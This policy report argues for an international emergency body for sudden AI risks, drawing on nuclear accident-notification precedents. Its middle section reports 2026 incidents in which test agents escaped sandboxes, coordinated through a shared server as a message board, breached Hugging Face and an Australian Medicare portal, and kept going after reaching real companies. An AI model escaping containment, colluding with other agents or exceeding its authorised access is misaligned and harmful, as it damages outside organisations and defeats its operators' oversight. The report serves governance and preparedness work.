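# An International Emergency Body for Sudden AI Risks: Precedents, Triggers and Authority

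## What an emergency body for AI would be for

An international emergency body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a standing institution that responds when an AI system causes serious harm, escapes its operators' control, or proves far more capable than anyone had prepared for. It would receive alerts from companies and governments, judge how serious they are, and coordinate or order temporary measures within hours or weeks. No such institution exists in late 2026, and the field has no settled name for one, though "stabilisation body" is a fitting description. Other dangers have had emergency arrangements for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a global health emergency, and a 1986 convention obliges states to warn one another of nuclear accidents.

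The case for a similar body for AI starts with how few companies train the most capable models. Most of these companies, known as frontier developers, are in the United States and China. A dangerous capability can therefore first appear on one company's servers, during training or testing, where no outsider sees it. Once people use or steal the model, its effects can reach many countries in a day, while diplomacy takes months. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London institute Chatham House, points out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. It also finds that no international institution yet looks suited to handling a global AI crisis.

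How much anyone could do in such a crisis depends partly on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict the model, repair it or switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, as with an open-weight model, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and no one can recall it. Theft has much the same effect, which supports the recommendation in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) that governments work to protect model weights.

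Much of governments' expertise is in AI security institutes (called "safety" institutes in some countries), public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and committed £100 million over two years. The institutes belong to an international network and run joint tests, and some have agreements with developers that give them access to models. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal duties in a crisis, beyond advising and monitoring.

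### Incidents, near misses, capability shocks and emergencies

*Name it to tame it*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposes definitions that regulators in different countries could share. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, meaning injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Emergency planning needs a slightly wider definition, because a system that has broken out of its test environment is a cause for alarm before it has hurt anyone. In this wider sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits. For example, a software agent told to tidy a hospital's records might delete the week's surgical schedule,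 causing forty patients to miss their operations. The hospital, the supplier and the national regulator can deal with that among themselves.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an agent under test might obtain working passwords for a regional power grid, and an engineer might happen to notice and cancel them in time. The OECD's closest term, "AI hazard", is broader. According to *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, a summary by the British trade association techUK, a serious hazard includes any circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident, whether or not anything came close. Near misses deserve attention because the same flaw may exist in other systems. Aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from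 General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, lists near-miss reporting among the choices facing designers of an AI incident reporting system. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), no binding AI framework yet requires near-miss reporting.

A capability shock is a jump in what AI systems can do that is faster or larger than governments and defenders had prepared for. Suppose a developer discovers, within days of training a model, that it can break into almost any phone on the market, while the phone makers would need three months to fix the flaws. The model followed its instructions, and nobody has been harmed. Reporting rules based on harm can miss such a case. Gomez and colleagues found that both the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, in most cases require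 a harmful outcome before reporting becomes mandatory. However, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), developers are asked under the EU's code of practice to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier, so that the authorities can plan.

An AI emergency is an incident or a sudden jump in AI capabilities so serious and urgent that ordinary procedures are too slow. Suppose copies of a stolen model, running on rented servers in four countries, are breaking into water utilities in a dozen others and getting into more every hour. Police can ask a foreign government to seize a server, but the copies will have moved by the time the request arrives.

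### The six links of an emergency response

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) offers a good test case, in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. An emergency system needs six links to answer questions such as who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power could stop the model.

Someone has to *detect* the escape, probably an engineer at the developer or the cloud company who notices unexpected traffic. Otherwise, the first sign of trouble is the damage. The company must then *notify* its government, which must notify other states or an international body. The company may not report the escape, since developers see most hazards first and, as Gomez and colleagues observe, have the least institutional incentive to report them. Experts next *assess* whether the model has really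 escaped, what it can do and how far it could spread. Without an assessment, governments act on rumour, and may cut off much of a country's cloud services because of a logging error or ignore a real escape.

An authorised person or body must then *declare* that an emergency exists. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post, asks "who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency?" If nobody has that job, each government waits for another to move and no one is sure whether emergency powers apply. Next, the authorities must *act*, for example by cutting off the rented computers. A system that cannot do this can only raise the alarm. Last, the authorities must *stand down*, lifting the measures once the danger has passed. Without an agreed way of doing this, temporary restrictions become permanent, or end too early because people grow impatient.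 Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is most worried about lifting containment too early, because an escaped system may have left dormant copies on other machines that could restart the emergency.

Computer-security teams already follow a similar cycle. Gruetzemacher matches the steps of detection, verification, response and recovery to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Notification and declaration matter more internationally, because the company that knows about the problem, the government that can give orders and the countries at risk are different parties. Governments can set up several of the steps domestically. The index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives credit for emergency plans that cover AI, coordination between agencies and exercises with AI scenarios.

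An emergency response that lacks one capability may be worth very little. Mengesha and colleagues used a library of invented crises to rate whether each of 13 government capabilities had a realistic substitute. In some loss-of-control scenarios 12 of the 13 had none, so the team infers that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". These ratings are uncertain, because the team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had listed, rating each at most twice. But its point about reporting laws does not depend on the ratings. A duty to report achieves little if the agency that receives the report cannot contain the danger reported.

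### How it differs from other institutions

A licensing regulator routinely decides whether companies may train or release AI models. An emergency body would act when something has gone wrong or is about to, including with models that a regulator had approved.

A scientific panel gathers and weighs evidence so that governments have a shared understanding of the risks. The United Nations has created one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Periodic reports from such a panel can help officials recognise an emergency, but the panel has no one on call when an emergency happens.

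A hotline connects two governments. Moscow and Washington set one up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 so that their leaders could reach each other directly in an emergency. Over it, each government learns only what the other chooses to share. A hotline includes no independent assessment and gives no information to other countries affected by the emergency.

An emergency measure responds to one event and ends when the event does, while a treaty that bans or caps AI development has a different purpose and lasts much longer. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last until researchers have justified confidence that they can continue safely, perhaps after decades. Before any Halt, Barnett and Scher want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and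 restrict dangerous AI activity. A body that ordered a two-week stop to a single training run would need some of the same means, so a government that opposes a moratorium could reasonably ask whether the emergency body was a first step toward one.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that states should set up a standing international body before a crisis arrives depends on five premises, all of which must be true. If national responses were enough, governments would only have to link the agencies they already have. If governments could improvise an effective joint response once a crisis began, they could wait. And if states would never let the body act, it could do little more than collect alerts and give advice.

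1. Serious shocks are plausible. Experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, Mengesha and colleagues note, and new capabilities can emerge abruptly. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of the environment, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, takes the uncertainty itself as a reason to prepare for a speedy response. One of the cases that Gomez and colleagues studied involved a coding agent that researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work; its operator remains unidentified. Yet nobody can put a reliable probability on a sudden shock, and AI may do most of its damage slowly, as the UK's risk register assumes when it classes AI as a chronic risk.

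2. The effects of such shocks cross borders. In May 2017 the ransomware WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it badly disrupted British hospitals although its makers had not singled them out. AI adds a further route, because banks, hospitals and food distributors in many countries may come to depend on the same few providers. But an effect that crosses borders can have a cause that does not: if the model runs only in one country's data centres, that country's government can order it off.

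3. National responses alone would be too slow or would conflict. Governments have begun to prepare separately. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), for example, examines only how well the US federal government could detect and respond to urgent AI threats. COVID-19 showed how far separate responses can diverge: Sweden relied on voluntary measures, China on strict controls and mandatory quarantine, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus. In an AI emergency one state might shut a model down while its neighbour kept a copy running, and Gruetzemacher expects that dealing with a system entrenched in several countries would take either coordination or violations of other states' sovereignty. An international body could be slower still, however, since forums that work by consensus deliberate at a pace that Wilkinson and colleagues themselves think unsuited to an emergency.

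4. Arrangements made beforehand work better than improvised ones. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and many of the powers they needed. Diplomats agreed the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases relatively fast because a full draft had existed for years. Mengesha and colleagues judged that all but one of their 13 capabilities needed preparation in advance. The historical evidence is thinner than it looks. Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises to compare, and COVID-19, their example of improvisation, struck a world that already had the WHO and an emergency procedure, so that having an institution on paper was plainly not enough. Preparation can also aim at the wrong target: pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the plans failed to anticipate the symptomless spread that defined COVID-19.

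5. States would let the body act. Disasters have moved governments before: after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 they concluded binding nuclear conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. This sits badly with the need to prepare, because a body that states accept only after a disaster will not be there for that disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues propose to get round the difficulty with agreements that diplomats draft in advance and leave dormant until the politics change. For now, by their account, the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreement and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, so the two governments whose consent matters most are the least likely to give it.

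## What a sudden AI emergency looks like

The events of 2026 offer a first check on whether serious AI shocks happen. The evidence for jumps in capability consists mostly of test scores and companies' ratings of their own models, which are easy to misread. Incidents are better documented, in server logs, emails and official timelines that sometimes show to the hour when a system went wrong and when somebody noticed.

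### Jumps in capability

One of the year's sharpest rises in AI performance was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a human, and humans can solve every game. When the ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. On 3 September, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

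That figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness is the same for every company's model, and a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. With another harness that uses OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 99.9%. The gap between the two results reflects different harnesses used on the same day, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower result as the jump that the benchmark supports. Even in the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting.

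The result surprised the people who built the test, who had expected that an AI model might solve a game but would need many more moves than a person. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize describes the model as a "step-function change" in what frontier systems can do. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had already reached about 30% on 24 July, so anyone following the results had nearly six weeks' notice that scores were rising.

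Unlike skill at unfamiliar games, skill at breaking into computers can be dangerous in itself, and OpenAI's ratings of its models' skill in this area rose quickly. Its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, has a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. In the 2025 edition, High covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September.

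A level is a decision that a company makes about a model, so a rise from one level to the next in seven months can make progress look more abrupt than it was. OpenAI applied the February rating as a precaution, before it had proof that the model had crossed the threshold. The underlying test scores rose less sharply. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, Astra solved 42.4% of tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 30.3%, according to figures that the programmer Simon Willison took from OpenAI's launch material. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. These gains are substantial but much smaller than the rise on ARC-AGI-3.

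Launch-day figures are also a poor basis for an urgent decision. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Officials asked to assess a new model within hours would have been using numbers that the company was still revising.

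### How a steady trend can cross a threshold suddenly

The best evidence against sudden jumps is the Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI produces by combining many tests into a single score. The highest score rose from 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate of about 14 that Epoch has measured since September 2024, so Astra's score is roughly in line with the trend. A sceptic can therefore argue that AI capabilities are improving quickly but predictably, and that governments need good forecasts more than an emergency service.

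However, a combined score averages many abilities, and one of them can rise sharply while others stay the same. There is also an arithmetical reason why a dangerous ability can appear late but quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network attack of 32 steps. Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of succeeding at each step, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attack. The model's chance of completing the attack is then p³².

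| Success at each step | Success in the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A seemingly modest improvement in the success rate at each step, from 90% to 98%, turns an attack that rarely works into one that works half the time. Real attacks allow more room for error, because an agent can retry a step or look for another way in, and failures tend to cluster on the hardest steps. The table therefore makes the effect look more precise than it is, but the general pattern should hold for any task in which many things must go right.

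Much also depends on how quickly engineers can repair flaws. A model that finds flaws slightly faster than they can be repaired creates a problem that a slightly slower model does not. Tests of a single agent can also miss what a large group can do. In the July attack described below, agents that were supposed to work separately shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this took them well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone.

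None of this fully refutes the sceptic's argument. Someone who could see the success rate at each step would see the threshold coming and could prepare without any alarm. But the developer usually sees those figures first, so a rise that looks gradual inside the company can look sudden to everyone else on the day of release or the first accident.

Researchers also disagree about whether jumps will come faster once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, reported by the Brazilian magazine Exame, tentatively extrapolates that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate the work. But when Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents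 two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents did all the engineering, and the scientists behind the questions rejected both results. Epoch's index does not yet show a clear acceleration either. The possibility that jumps may come faster is a reason to plan for less warning, but the evidence does not establish that this has begun.

### Four incidents and their timelines

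The incidents of 2026 are easier to judge. In each case below, an AI model being tested or trained got into someone else's computer systems.

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Those affected heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters systems at three companies | May | July | Before 18 September; exact date unclear | 18 September |
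| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the attack itself | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, was the most serious. OpenAI trains and tests agents in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Many of these had no internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file, and over the following weeks agents came to use the server as a message board. By 26 May they had also found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed both developments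 around then, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp their importance until much later.

More warning signs followed. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again and had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the record as a series of signals that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

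The attack was quick. On 11 July, agents looking for help with their test tasks began extracting passwords and keys from Hugging Face's servers. Within two days they had run commands on dozens of its machines and copied four private stores of code. Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. While Hugging Face investigated, the developer did not know that its own agents were responsible.

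OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, after the agents had turned to the company's own network. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. In that time, according to OpenAI's log, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to the company's security tools, and took control of a machine in one of its computer clusters. The next day, OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and notified Hugging Face.

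Outsiders have checked only part of this story. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their main findings are that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026). But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so the public depends largely on the company's own account of the missed signs in May and June.

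The Medicare case did far less damage but took far longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards a question about public spending on medicines. The agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal after being denied some of the data. This happened at about four or five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time, according to documents that the government later tabled in parliament and that Information Age describes in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Nobody noticed until the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI's security team to search through billions of earlier runs. The team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

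OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses to collect security tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the offices of the prime minister and other senior ministers heard about the break-in on 19 September.

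The first warning was also wrong in one respect. OpenAI's email said that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the incidents, and the company's fuller account, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the agents' contact with three other Australian health and crime-statistics sites "entirely normal". OpenAI then disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key on one of these sites and had tried, without success, to get past the controls on another. In both cases officials at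 first had little information beyond what the developer told them.

The Google and Anthropic cases arose in tests that had let models onto the open internet by mistake. In a test run by the security firm Irregular, Gemini was supposed to attack a fictional company but reached three real ones, in some instances by guessing passwords. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Google said it had told the three businesses. It saw no need to tell the public because Gemini had stopped on its own, as Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* explains. The Brussels Times reports that Google detected the incidents in July, whereas Qazinform reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of that month.

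Anthropic's models did more, breaching three organisations. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that a malicious software package published by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Unlike Gemini, Claude reportedly carried on after recognising that it had reached real companies.

Sabin (2026) observed in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that by 18 September Google was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed such a lapse. The cases are not all independent, though their number makes the problem look widespread. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported incidents in tests by Irregular. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Irregular as saying that it told the developers concerned in late July and has fixed the known faults on its side. A weakness at one supplier can therefore cause incidents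 at several developers at once. If each developer investigates only its own models, they may all miss the common cause.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in these incidents. OpenAI's review found no sign that its agent had reached any patient's records, and Marles called the effect of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". Most of the models involved were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI maintains that the protections on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. This is reassuring about public products, but less so about the next generation of models, which exist first in these internal settings. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

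The attack was not an isolated case. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The total number of such cases is unknown. The Medicare breach was discovered only because an unrelated and much more prominent incident had led OpenAI to review its logs.

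### How much changes in 83 days

From the break-in at the Medicare portal to OpenAI's email took 83 days. One way to judge such a delay is to ask how far AI moved in the meantime. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Estimates from 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic suggest that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every four months, or 122 days. Over 83 days it would therefore grow by a factor of

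2^(83/122) ≈ 1.6.

If the best system in June could manage a ten-hour task, the best system in September would manage one of about 16 hours. Task length would grow by 36% in the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, by 18% in the next 29 days, before it sent the email, and by about 5% in the last nine, before the news reached the prime minister's office. On these figures, Australia had most to gain from earlier detection at OpenAI, then from a quicker email, and least from a faster handover inside its own government.

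The factor of 1.6 indicates how quickly a warning becomes outdated. By the time Australian officials learned how one OpenAI model had behaved in June, OpenAI had begun releasing a stronger one. The calculation does not measure how much harm the delay did. The agent that entered the portal did not become more capable before the email was sent, and a system that handles tasks 1.6 times as long is not 1.6 times as dangerous. METR also regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is least certain for the newest models.

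The agents in the Hugging Face attack took less than two days to get from the first stolen keys to the company's private code. The trend adds about 1% in that time, so better forecasts of AI progress would have made little difference that weekend. It would have helped more if someone with the authority to stop the tests had understood the alert of 27 June.

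## How nuclear accidents are reported across borders

The best-tested rules for warning other countries about an accident come from nuclear power, and they exist because the Soviet government did not promptly disclose the Chernobyl accident. A reactor at the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff searched their own plant for a leak until other Swedish stations reported the same fallout and the wind direction suggested it came from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion.

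Five months after the Chernobyl accident, states adopted two treaties. The Early Notification Convention obliges them to warn one another of nuclear accidents, and the Assistance Convention sets the terms for requesting and giving help. States negotiated both at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The notification treaty could enter into force 30 days after only three states had consented to it, and it did so on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

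Agreement came quickly partly because much of the drafting already existed. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on emergency help and on warnings across borders. Chernobyl also changed the politics. Western European governments had learned of the fallout from their own instruments, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who needed to repair his reputation, proposed a system of prompt warnings in May. The treaties also required little of the states that signed them. They contain no inspections, no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report. These weak terms probably sped up the talks considerably, but their drawbacks became clear in 2017.

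### What a state must report

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies to accidents that meet three conditions, set out in Article 1. The accident must involve a listed activity of a member state, or of a person or company under its jurisdiction. Radioactive material must be escaping or likely to escape. The release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

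The treaty covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", a phrase broad enough to include reactors on ships and submarines. It also covers fuel and waste plants, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioactive materials used in medicine, industry, farming, research and spacecraft. Because a likely release is enough to require a warning, a government should give one before anything has escaped. But the treaty does not cover an accident that stays inside the building, even if a release was narrowly avoided. The government responsible for the plant is also the first to judge whether a release could matter to other countries.

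Under Article 2, that government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any state that the release may physically affect what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" send technical data. Article 5 lists eight kinds:

- the time, place and nature of the accident;
- the facility or activity involved;
- the cause and the likely course of events;
- the make-up, quantity and height of the release;
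- weather and water conditions;
- monitoring results;
- protective measures outside the site;
- the predicted behaviour of the release.

The government need only report the data "then available" to it, but it must send updates as it learns more. It therefore cannot delay a warning on the grounds that it does not yet know the cause.

The IAEA must pass the warning on at once to its members and to any other state that may be affected. Article 7 requires every member state to name a contact point available at all hours. Under Article 8, a state that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state outside the treaty can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system.

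The treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover, and the drafters left weapons accidents to this voluntary clause. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have declared that they will report such accidents. If two members disagree about the treaty, they must negotiate, and after a year either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of both arbitration and the court when it joins.

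The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the convention, four of them international organisations. Thirty-one of the listed countries have at least one working nuclear power plant.

### Who helps, and on whose terms

Under the second treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), any member state that needs help can ask another member or the IAEA, even if the accident happened elsewhere. It must say what kind of help it wants, as far as it can. A state that receives a request must answer promptly, but it can refuse. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* confirms that each state decides whether it can help, how much and on what terms. Members must tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they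 could offer.

Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the state that asked for help directs the whole operation on its territory. The helping state names a supervisor for its own people and equipment, and the supervisor must work with the local authorities. When a helping state decides whether to charge for its help, it must consider the nature and origin of the accident and the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear plants. If it charges, the state that asked for help must reimburse it promptly.

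Helpers receive broad legal protection. The host may not arrest or prosecute them for what they do on duty, tax them for that work or seize their equipment. It may not sue the helping state over deaths, injuries or damage that occur on its territory during the work. It must also handle claims from third parties, and it must pay compensation if helpers die or their equipment is lost, except where the person responsible committed wilful misconduct. Helpers must respect local law and stay out of domestic politics. A state can exclude many of these protections when it joins, or withhold the protection against lawsuits in cases of gross negligence. Either side can end the assistance by written notice after consulting the other.

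### The machinery behind the treaties

A duty to warn "forthwith" is of little use unless someone is always available to receive the warning. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna keeps a duty manager and specialists in reactors, radiation and security on call at all hours, and the manager can call in more staff for continuous shifts. Governments send the centre standard forms. The centre confirms that each message came from an official contact point, then checks that it is clear and consistent. It publishes the messages on a password-protected website, now called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The IAEA keeps the list of contact points private so that the lines stay free for emergencies.

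States register teams and equipment that can assist other countries in RANET, the Response and Assistance Network. When a state requests help, the IAEA can send a fact-finding mission, recommend which registered teams to call on and help the parties agree on a plan. Separately, the country where an event happened rates its seriousness for the public on the INES scale, from level 1 (an anomaly) to level 7 (a major accident). This rating does not trigger any duty under the treaties. The IAEA also runs regular exercises, known as ConvEx, which range from checks that contact points respond to full rehearsals of a severe accident every few years.

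### Fukushima and the demand for analysis

The system faced its hardest test on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. *IAEA Activities in Response to the Fukushima Accident* (IAEA, 2011) gives a timeline to the minute.

| Time after the earthquake | Event |
|---|---|
| 56 minutes | The IAEA's duty manager hears of the earthquake and of the nuclear plants at risk |
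| 1 hour 35 minutes | The IAEA reaches Japan's nuclear regulator |
| 2 hours 20 minutes | The IAEA posts its first information for other governments |
| 2 hours 59 minutes | A Japanese message mentions only the Onagawa plant |
| 3 hours 59 minutes | A second message mentions Fukushima Daiichi |
| 14 hours 16 minutes | The IAEA publishes its first status summary |
| About 28 hours | The IAEA sends all contact points an update on the explosion at Unit 1 |

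The IAEA began responding to the emergency at Fukushima Daiichi before Japan contacted it. Its earthquake specialists raised the alarm because they knew where the reactors were, and its staff then contacted Tokyo. Six minutes before Japan's message about the plant arrived, the IAEA had already asked weather centres to model where a release from it might travel.

In the 2011 Fukushima accident, the staff on duty mattered more than which treaty provisions Japan invoked. Japan supplied its information under Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention, which is voluntary, and never formally invoked the Assistance Convention, although on 15 March it asked for experts in monitoring and health. The IAEA runs its emergency system whether or not a state invokes the treaties. By early June it had published more than 1,100 documents on its restricted website, over 950 of them messages from Japan.

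The system did, then, pass on information. Critics complained at the time that the IAEA was slow to offer its own assessment, and the timeline partly supports them. The early status summaries relied on information from Japanese contact points. The IAEA formed its teams to analyse the reactors and the radiation on 15 March, four days into the accident, and its first monitoring team began work in Japan on 18 March. The IAEA's report, which is its own account of its performance, does not address the complaint. In the IAEA's defence, the plant had lost power to many of its instruments, so even the operator did not know the state of the reactors. Japan was also slow to raise its public rating of the accident, which started at level 4 and reached level 7 only after a month.

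Governments responded by widening the IAEA's role. An action plan of September 2011 asked it to analyse the available information in an emergency and set out possible scenarios, in addition to passing on official messages. The IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in air in Europe* (2020), a status report on a later and smaller event, lists the analysis and scenarios as part of the agency's role "where appropriate and/or possible". The qualification is necessary because the IAEA still depends on what governments give it.

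### The ruthenium cloud that nobody claimed

In late September 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began to detect ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel and is normally absent from the air. According to IRSN (2023), the French radiation-protection institute, pumps at such stations draw tens to hundreds of cubic metres of air an hour through a filter, staff collect the filter after a day to a week, and a laboratory measures its gamma rays. This method can detect minute traces but is poor at showing when they arrived. The IAEA's *Status of Measurements of Ru-106 and Ru-103 in Europe* (2017) lists one filter at a Bulgarian nuclear plant that had collected air from 15 September to 2 October, so its reading could not show which day the cloud had passed.

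According to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*, the Incident and Emergency Centre formally asked for measurements. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that 36 countries sent results. The highest reading, in Bucharest, was 0.145 becquerels per cubic metre (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), which was too low to endanger health. All 36 countries, and nine others that had no monitoring data, denied that anything had happened on their territory. The IAEA concluded that it could not locate the source unless a state reported a release.

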